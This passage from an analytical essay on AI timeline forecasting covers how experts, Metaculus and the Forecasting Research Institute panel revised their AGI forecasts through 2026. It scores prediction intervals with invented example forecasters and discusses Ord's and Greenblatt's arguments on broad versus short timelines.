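METR's report led other people to revise their forecasts too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Such statements show that a forecast has moved but give little information about how wide its uncertainty range is.

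Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI news, gave a wider forecast. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. One argument for a wide forecast is that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change when a milestone arrives. Mowshowitz advised against any plan that depends on superintelligence arriving in 2027 or on it not arriving then. The philosopher Toby Ord has also argued for broad timelines.

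Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But he also reported that many people were sceptical, and worried that some were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. The weak points in the evidence are the redactions, METR's guess about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and the assumptions under which progress had sped up by only 10%.

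Mowshowitz also thought many of the November revisions were months overdue, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already been describing rapid progress inside their companies. If so, people learned less from METR than the size of these revisions suggests, because they were also responding to earlier evidence they had ignored.

### A panel that answered the same question twice

In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked panellists how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. They spread their probability over the levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average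 expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so these increases aren't due to changes in the panel's membership.

Many participants changed their views much more than the small average changes suggest. About a quarter moved by more than a full level, 15% upwards and 11% downwards. People with access to the same public news over nine months therefore often revised in opposite directions.

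Disagreement fell both between the two groups and among the experts. The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' averages fell from 0.36 to 0.17, and the share of experts whose most likely level was "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Neither change measures whether individuals became more certain. In 2026 the experts' average distribution gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, but that spread mixes individual uncertainty with disagreement between experts. Comparing the width of each person's two distributions would show whether their own uncertainty had changed.

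The institute asked whether and when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Its definition requires a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' quartiles for the date were 2039, 2050 and 2065.

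Removing that assumption makes the forecast much wider. The experts gave a one-in-five chance to no such agreement this century, so the probabilities at the three quartiles must be multiplied by 80%. This gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Interpolating linearly between these points, and on to 80% in 2100, puts the unconditional quartiles at about 2042, 2058 and 2091. The quartile range grows from 26 years to about 49, and the relative width from 3 to about 4. These figures combine typical answers to separate questions, so they may not match any one expert's view, but quoting 2039 to 2065 as the experts' uncertainty leaves out the chance of no agreement this century.

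The panel's end-of-year forecast was nearly reached before the survey closed. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The experts' median implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months. At the 4.5-month doubling time Lifland estimated in April, it would have reached about 5.5 hours by the end of the year. The experts therefore seem to have expected progress to slow. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from the Mythos result, and the experts gave a 50% chance that AI would not reach it until after 2030.

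### Metaculus in June and December

Metaculus users had moved their forecast for general AI later during 2025. The Metaculus listing from June 2026 shows a median only four months earlier than in October 2025, but a narrower distribution:

| Date of copy | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Quartile range | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | 16.6 years | 6.6 |
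| 20 June 2026 | March 2029 | February 2033 | June 2041 | 12.2 years | 5.5 |

This is an unusually clear case of narrowing, because both quartiles moved towards the median and both measures of width fell. If the October dates had stayed the same, relative width would have risen to about 8. The range could still have narrowed because different people were forecasting or because users agreed more closely, rather than because individuals became more certain.

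The forecast for weakly general AI widened, with the gap between its quartiles growing from 4.4 years in August 2025 to 5.3 years in June 2026, when the quartiles were November 2026 and March 2032. Its median moved from October 2027 to June 2028, a delay about as long as the time between the two forecasts.

By early December, the Metaculus median for general AI was 15 April 2030, almost three years earlier than in June. The time left until the median had fallen from 6.6 years to 3.4. The June quartiles imply about a one-in-three chance of general AI by April 2030, so the new median was well within the range that users had thought plausible. The December page gives only the median, so it is unclear whether the narrowing of early 2026 continued or reversed.

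### Benjamin Todd's scoring

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared recent forecasts with what had happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, AI experts had done somewhat better, and AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

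Todd had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025 and scored those forecasts too. Three of the outcomes were inside Todd's intervals and two were far above them:

| Question | Todd's median forecast | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
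| Time horizon at 80% success | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | On track |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion by the end of 2026 | Perhaps too high, but inside the interval |

Three hits out of five is weak evidence about calibration. If these were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer hits about a quarter of the time. Todd also counted the time-horizon and revenue questions as hits when they still had more than two months left.

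Todd gave two main reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and many of Todd's forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one. A median between the two trends can be reasonable, but the interval should be wide enough to include both. Todd had also treated every benchmark point as the same amount of progress, when a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards. Both corrections mainly move the median, so they are not evidence that Todd decided to widen the intervals.

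On FrontierMath, whether forecasters seem to have overestimated or underestimated progress depends on the date. People who answered AI Digest's survey after o3 expected a record score of about 50% by the end of 2025, but it was 40.7%. The record then rose by 3.1 in log-odds by September 2026, compared with 0.8 in all of 2025. Anyone who had responded to the 2025 result by expecting slower progress would have greatly underestimated the 2026 gains. Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated progress also needs an exception for that survey, because Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* judged its median forecasts for 2025 to be mostly good.

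The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median predicted date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most panellists on the benchmarks, had given this only a 7% chance by December 2027.

### Earlier, later, then earlier again

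A common account is that forecasters shortened their AGI timelines in 2023 and 2024, lengthened them in 2025 and shortened them again in 2026. A chart of people who had each published at least two forecasts broadly shows this pattern, and everyone on it who revised their forecast between January and April 2026 shortened their timeline. However, the chart groups the forecasts into four dates, the forecasts are for somewhat different milestones, and some of the intervals are estimates, so it is better evidence of the direction of the revisions than of the width of the intervals.

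The first part of the account fits Lifland but not Kokotajlo. According to the AI Futures Project's history, Lifland's median was 2038 in January 2024, 2035 in mid-2024 and 2032 in December 2024. Kokotajlo's stayed at 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025, a period that includes GPT-4 and o3.

Some forecasters shortened their timelines in 2025 and then lengthened them. In a podcast recorded in January 2026, Wiblin (2026) described short timelines sweeping the AI world after the first reasoning models, followed by a swing to dates even later than before. The Metaculus median for general AI and Lifland's median both reversed in this way. A chart that compares only the start and end of the year would not show the reversal.

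Forecasters who lengthened their timelines in 2025 could also have become more certain. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because unusually fast progress had not appeared. It also described a reasonable case for raising the chance that this would happen by 2033, since the steady trend in time horizons had become easier to trust, but judged the first argument stronger. Accepting both arguments would move probability from the early tail to the middle of the distribution.

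Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project both shortened their timelines in 2026, as did Metaculus forecasters, but at different times. Kokotajlo and Lifland had made large revisions by April, while the Metaculus median had barely moved by June. The two share a model and much of their evidence, so their agreement counts for less than two independent revisions would.

The changes of direction are some evidence against a simple bias in which forecasters always revise too little and so have to keep moving the same way, but they don't show that each revision improved the forecast. In February 2025, the Metaculus median for general AI was April 2030. It later moved to June 2033, and in December 2026 it was April 2030 again, so a forecaster who ignored the news in between would have ended up with the same median.

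## How better updating would have scored on the same record

After the MATH and MMLU results of June 2022, forecasters had some errors to learn from and a year before the next results. We can therefore apply a few simple rules for revising a forecast, using only what was known in July 2022, and score them on the results of June 2023.

### The interval score

The interval score grades an interval with a single number, and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an interval from *l* to *u* and a probability of 1 − *α* that it will contain the outcome. Her score is

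(*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval)

The interval's width always adds to the forecaster's penalty, and a miss adds more. For a 90% interval, *α* is 0.1, so each point by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 20 to the penalty. For an 80% interval, each point adds 10.

These penalties reward a forecaster for reporting the interval she actually believes. Raising the top of a 90% interval by one point always adds 1 to her score, but subtracts about 20 if the outcome lies above the interval. The change therefore improves her expected score only if the chance of such an outcome is more than 5%. She does best with 5% of her probability above the interval and, by the same argument, 5% below it.

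Hypermind's first MATH forecast shows how heavily the score penalizes a large miss. The median forecast was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. If we generously assume that the top of the forecasters' 90% interval was 20%, and that the bottom was equally far from the median in log-odds, the interval ran from 7.8% to 20%. It scores 12.2 for width and 20 × 30.3 = 606 for the miss, a total of 618. An interval from 0% to 100% would have scored 100.

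### Three forecasters in July 2022

Carla, Dev and Erin are invented forecasters who each give 90% intervals for the best MATH and MMLU scores on 30 June 2023. They know the June 2022 results and the earlier records, but nothing later.

Carla adopts Hypermind's real medians from July 2022, 64.1% for MATH and 72.5% for MMLU, but keeps the width of the 2021 forecasts. The exact width is unknown, so she gets the widest intervals consistent with the record, which extend 0.54 in log-odds on either side of the median for MATH and 0.44 for MMLU. For MATH, the median is ln(0.641/0.359) = 0.58, so her limits are 0.04 and 1.12, or 51.0% and 75.4%. For MMLU, they are 0.53 and 1.41, or about 63% and 80.4%. The best score on a benchmark cannot fall, so she raises the lower limit for MMLU to the existing best of 67.5%.

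Dev uses the same medians but sets his width from past errors. In the 2022 round, results on the four benchmarks differed from the median forecasts by +1.94 (MATH), +0.44 (MMLU), +0.12 (video recognition) and −0.18 (altered images) in log-odds. The average of the squared errors is (3.76 + 0.20 + 0.01 + 0.03)/4 = 1.00, so his typical error, the square root of that average, is also 1.00. Under a bell curve, a 90% interval extends 1.65 typical errors on either side of the median. His upper limits are 0.58 + 1.65 = 2.23 for MATH and 0.97 + 1.65 = 2.62 for MMLU, or 90.3% and 93.2%. Both lower limits fall below the existing records, so he raises them to match.

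Erin ignores Hypermind and extends the trend. She draws a straight line in log-odds through the first and latest records on each benchmark:

- On MATH, the record went from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, or from −2.60 to 0.01. Another year at that rate gives 1.99, or 88%.
- On MMLU, it went from GPT-3's 43.9% in July 2020 to Chinchilla's 67.5% in March 2022, or from −0.25 to 0.73. Another 15 months gives 1.46, or 81%.

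A line through two points is unreliable for forecasting, so she makes her intervals 1.5 times as wide as Dev's, extending 2.48 on either side. Her upper limits are therefore 98.9% and 98.1%.

The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU:

| Forecaster | MATH interval | MATH score | MMLU interval | MMLU score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla (moves median only) | 51.0–75.4 | 24.4 | 67.5–80.4 | 132.9 | 157.3 |
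| Dev (width from past errors) | 50.3–90.3 | 40.0 | 67.5–93.2 | 25.7 | 65.7 |
| Erin (trend, widened errors) | 50.3–98.9 | 48.6 | 67.5–98.1 | 30.6 | 79.2 |
| Existing record to 100% | 50.3–100 | 49.7 | 67.5–100 | 32.5 | 82.2 |

Carla did best on MATH but lost everything on MMLU, where a miss of 6.0 points lowered her score by 120. If her curve was bell-shaped in log-odds, she had given less than a 1 in 1,000 chance to an MMLU result that high. Dev's extra width lowered his score by 28.4 points over the two benchmarks but prevented a loss of 120, so it would break even if a miss that size happened in about one round out of four.

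Erin's extra widening did not help this time. With Dev's width around her own medians, she would have scored about 67. Her trend line was also 18 points too high on MATH, where progress slowed after the jump, and 5 points too low on MMLU.

The forecaster in the last row of the table, who knows only the existing record, easily beats Carla and almost ties with Erin. Part of the reason is that the scores being forecast stop at 100%, which limits the penalty for a very wide interval. If we measure width and misses in log-odds, Dev (4.1) still beats Erin (7.6), who still beats Carla (10.5), but an interval reaching 100% is infinitely wide and scores infinitely badly.

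### Two results, one model

I would not put much weight on Dev's victory when choosing a method. Both records came from versions of GPT-4, so the two results are closer to one test than two. Google's Flan-PaLM had reached 75.2% on MMLU by October 2022. If the question had closed near that score, Carla would have scored 12.9 on MMLU, half of Dev's 25.7.

Dev's success also depends on pooling the errors from all four benchmarks, a choice that looks better in hindsight. MATH alone supplied 94% of the total squared error. If he had used only MMLU's past error of 0.44, his upper limit would have been 84.6% and his score about 53.

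The interval score also does not measure the middle of a forecast, where Dev's rule works badly. His bell curve puts 41% of its probability at or below the existing MMLU record, which would mean no progress in a year. Steinhardt had put the chance of a year without a record-setting language model at 18%. The record rose, so a score that uses the whole distribution would have penalised Dev for this.

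A fair test would fix the rules before anyone saw the outcomes. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) calls for such a test, a frozen backtest scored by proper scoring rules or interval coverage. It would still have too few independent outcomes. In the record of AI progress that Costa assembled, 52 of the 71 main quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme. By a standard concentration index, the 71 results were less diverse than if they had come equally from two sources.

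### How people revise after an error

Real forecasters often behave like Carla. *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, notes that people's 90% intervals contain the truth as little as 50% of the time. Professional forecasters are overconfident too. Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024) summarises an analysis of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists assign probabilities to ranges of growth, inflation and similar quantities. Across 16,559 forecasts, the economists were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. The Berkeley team found little sign of optimism, so the main fault was excessive precision.

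Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident* (2024) used the same survey to estimate the standard deviation of each respondent's forecasts from 1982 to 2022. Average uncertainty about next year's growth doubled when the pandemic arrived in 2020. Most respondents' mean inflation forecasts rose sharply between 2020 and 2022, but their average uncertainty about inflation did not rise much, even though inflation had just surprised them.

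Growth is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because forecasters could see that a pandemic made growth harder to predict without examining their own past errors. The uncertainty respondents reported also depended more on personal habit than on events. Some respondents' standard deviations stayed below one percentage point through most of the 40 years, while others' often exceeded two, and these differences were larger than any change in the average over time.

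Calibration also depended on the forecast horizon. Liberty Street Economics compared economists' squared errors with the variance they had stated. At horizons of one to two years, the squared errors were two to four times the stated variance, so the standard deviations should have been 1.4 to 2 times as wide. At horizons under a year, the economists tended to overstate their uncertainty. The long-horizon estimates are imprecise, and chance could explain the gap for inflation. Still, the habits that make a forecaster well calibrated on next quarter's benchmarks may not produce good intervals for 2030.

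Accurate feedback did not fully correct people's overconfidence in the accuracy of their estimates in experiments by Albert Mannes and Don Moore, which the Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors* describes. Participants estimated local temperatures. In some trials they earned lottery tickets for estimates that were correct or too high, and in others for estimates that were correct or too low. Someone who knows how inaccurate her estimates are should shift them a long way in the direction that still earns tickets. After feedback, participants shifted in the right direction, but not far enough. Mannes and Moore countered the overconfidence only when they exaggerated the feedback, making the errors look 2.5 times as large as they were.

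This favours a mechanical rule like Dev's over adjusting by feel. Multiplying Carla's original half-widths by 2.5 would have cut her total to about 58, better than Dev's, but that is a minor coincidence because the 2.5 applied to errors in temperature estimates, not to interval widths.

The feeling of surprise is also a doubtful guide because it partly reflects how sure someone was beforehand. *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, by Moore and Schatz, reports three studies in which people said how confident they were, learned whether they were right, and then said how surprised they felt. Those who had been more confident felt less surprised by correct answers. Two people can therefore react differently to the same result, a weakness that also affected Lifland's revision of 2022.

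Talking to other forecasters may not help either. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters for the cost of the most expensive training run in 2030. Discussion narrowed the gap, mostly because the experts lowered their forecasts, and the two groups ended at roughly $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence called this a massive underestimate and predicted a run costing more than $1 billion by 2025.

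Pavel Atanasov and colleagues studied a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament with more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions (*Small steps to accuracy*, 2020). The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while the less skilled tended to confirm their first judgement or make rare, large revisions.

Good forecasters can make small updates partly because they start close to the right answer and most geopolitical news arrives gradually. Some news calls for a larger update. When the MATH record went from about 7% to 50% in a day, raising a forecast by only two points would have been wrong. The study also concerned probabilities of events, not the width of distributions. The habit of revisiting a forecast often still carries over, and it would have caught the stale entries and missed results that hurt some of the benchmark forecasts.

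### Broad timelines and what to do with them

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. He reasons that well-informed people disagree a great deal about when AI will transform the world, and anyone with a narrow forecast must believe that most of their peers see things less clearly. He adds that many of those peers have broad distributions themselves. His main example is Kokotajlo, who then had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050.

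Ord's own forecast is broader still. It concerns AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. The median is 2038, and the 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

The argument from disagreement seems to me the stronger of the two. A forecaster's peers can narrow their distributions, as Kokotajlo has since done. In August 2026 his 80% interval for the Automated Coder covered little more than three years, though that is an easier milestone. Disagreement is harder to dismiss, provided the people who disagree have comparable knowledge and are forecasting the same thing.

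Ord thinks a broad forecast changes what people should work on. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will come sooner, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. New research fields and organisations also take years to produce results, but their benefits may be enormous. Ord wants governments to hedge more against early arrival, but suspects that people already working on AI risk may be neglecting slower projects.

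Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that most people should focus on short timelines anyway. Greenblatt accepted the broad distribution but gave about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He argued that if AI arrives soon, each person's work matters more, because fewer people will have worked on the problem and the danger will be greater. A world that resembles the present one is also easier to plan for. Work aimed at short timelines tends to remain useful if AI takes longer, while slow projects are less useful if it comes early.

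Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives within five years, as Ord estimates, and that work aimed at early arrival is useless if AI comes late, and vice versa. Early-focused work is then the better choice only if it does more than four times as much good when AI comes early as late-focused work does when AI comes late. If early-focused work keeps half the value of late-focused work when AI comes late, twice as much good is enough. At Greenblatt's 50%, any advantage is enough, though the two probabilities are for different milestones and so are not strictly comparable. A broad forecast therefore doesn't require people to spread their effort in proportion to it. Ord and Greenblatt could agree completely on the width of the forecast and still recommend different careers, because they disagree about how much more an early-focused project achieves.

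### Do wide forecasts carry any information?

One objection is that a forecast of "somewhere between 3 and 100 years" is useless. Ord anticipates this objection by imagining a policymaker who concludes that the forecasters have no idea when AI will arrive. Ord thinks that conclusion undersells the forecast but summarizes it better than a single date would.

The complaint has some force. Erin's intervals on MATH and MMLU were only 4% better than knowing the existing records, even though she put a fair amount of work into them. If widening leaves a forecast that close to uninformative, the forecaster should look for a better model instead of widening further.

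In the AI tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus, about 70% of the closing forecasts beat a uniform distribution over the question's range, which assumes no knowledge of where the answer will fall. The other 30% did worse. Neither more forecasts on a question nor a shorter wait for the answer was associated with better scores.

A wide date forecast can also be quite specific about what matters for decisions. Ord's implies a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years and 20% within five. Ord compares this to a mayor hearing that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. That forecast is useful even though the eruption might also be a century away. The mayor needs to know whether the 20% should be 2%, which depends very little on the length of the late tail.

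The danger in advising forecasters to widen their intervals is that they can easily do so by adding decades only at the far end, which would not have helped the superforecasters with the Olympiad gold medal. Suppose a forecaster's 80% interval for a milestone is 5 to 30 years away. She could extend only the far end, making it 5 to 100 years, or widen both ends by the same proportion, making it 3 to 50 years. If the milestone arrives in year 3, only the second interval includes it.

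The usual interval score is poorly suited to comparing these choices because it penalizes a year of width equally at either end. Measured in years, the original interval scores 25 + 20 = 45, the stretched one 115, and the proportional one 47. If she takes logarithms of the dates first, the scores are 6.9, 8.1 and 2.8, so the proportional interval has the lowest, and so best, score by a wide margin. I would score date forecasts on the log scale unless a plan depends on the width in years.

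This doesn't mean that forecasters should widen their uncertainty only towards early dates. According to Epoch AI's results, people who forecast FrontierMath after o3 expected more progress in 2025 than occurred. A forecaster who had learned only that AI beats expectations would have made the same mistake.

### What to write down at each revision

Most of the difficulties in reading past forecasts come from missing records, and a few lines at each revision would prevent them. For Dev's MMLU forecast of July 2022, they might look like this:

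| Entry | Dev's MMLU forecast |
|---|---|
| Question | Best official MMLU score by 30 June 2023 |
| Quantiles (5th, 50th, 95th) | 67.5%, 72.5%, 93.2% |
| Percentile of the last outcome | Above the 95th |
| Model doubted | That next year's error will be about 0.27 in log-odds, as the 2021 forecast assumed |
| Reason for the change in width | Errors on four benchmarks averaged 1.00 |

For a date forecast, I'd add the quartiles and the probability that the event never happens.

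A forecaster can measure her surprise by the percentile where the last outcome fell in her forecast, and over several revisions these percentiles become a record of her calibration. She should calculate each one from the forecast she made before the result came out. For AGI, she can use the percentiles from related benchmark forecasts instead.

A forecasting question needs to specify the version of the test as well as its name. METR revised its time-horizon test in 2026, and Costa compared seven AI systems that had taken both versions. A doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold rise on the new one, though with only seven systems the true figure could be anywhere from just over 2 to 2.6. A forecaster who had predicted doublings on the old test could therefore appear to have been surprised by AI progress when the difference came from METR's revision of the test.

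Steinhardt's experience shows the value of naming the doubted model, the entry people will be most tempted to skip. He had published his reasons for expecting a large gain on MATH, and he reviewed them in *AI forecasting two years in*. He had expected the largest improvement to come from a better way of choosing among a model's answers. That method did appear, but the contest's rules disqualified it. By his estimate, about 8 points of the actual gain came from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, and 11 from a larger, better-trained model with more data. He had forgotten that new models would have more data. His median was only 3.4 points too high, so without the written reasons he would have had little reason to look for the omission.

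Forecasters who change the width of an interval should record whether the reason was new evidence or something else. A forecaster may widen her interval because her past errors were large, because two models now seem equally plausible, or because she found a bug. She may narrow it because a colleague persuaded her. Other people's influence should be noted because it can change a forecast, as it does in Greenblatt's case. Greenblatt deliberately leaves out most of the adjustment for other experts' opinions, to stop forecasters from copying one another in a circle. With that adjustment, Greenblatt's distribution is a little wider and its median later.
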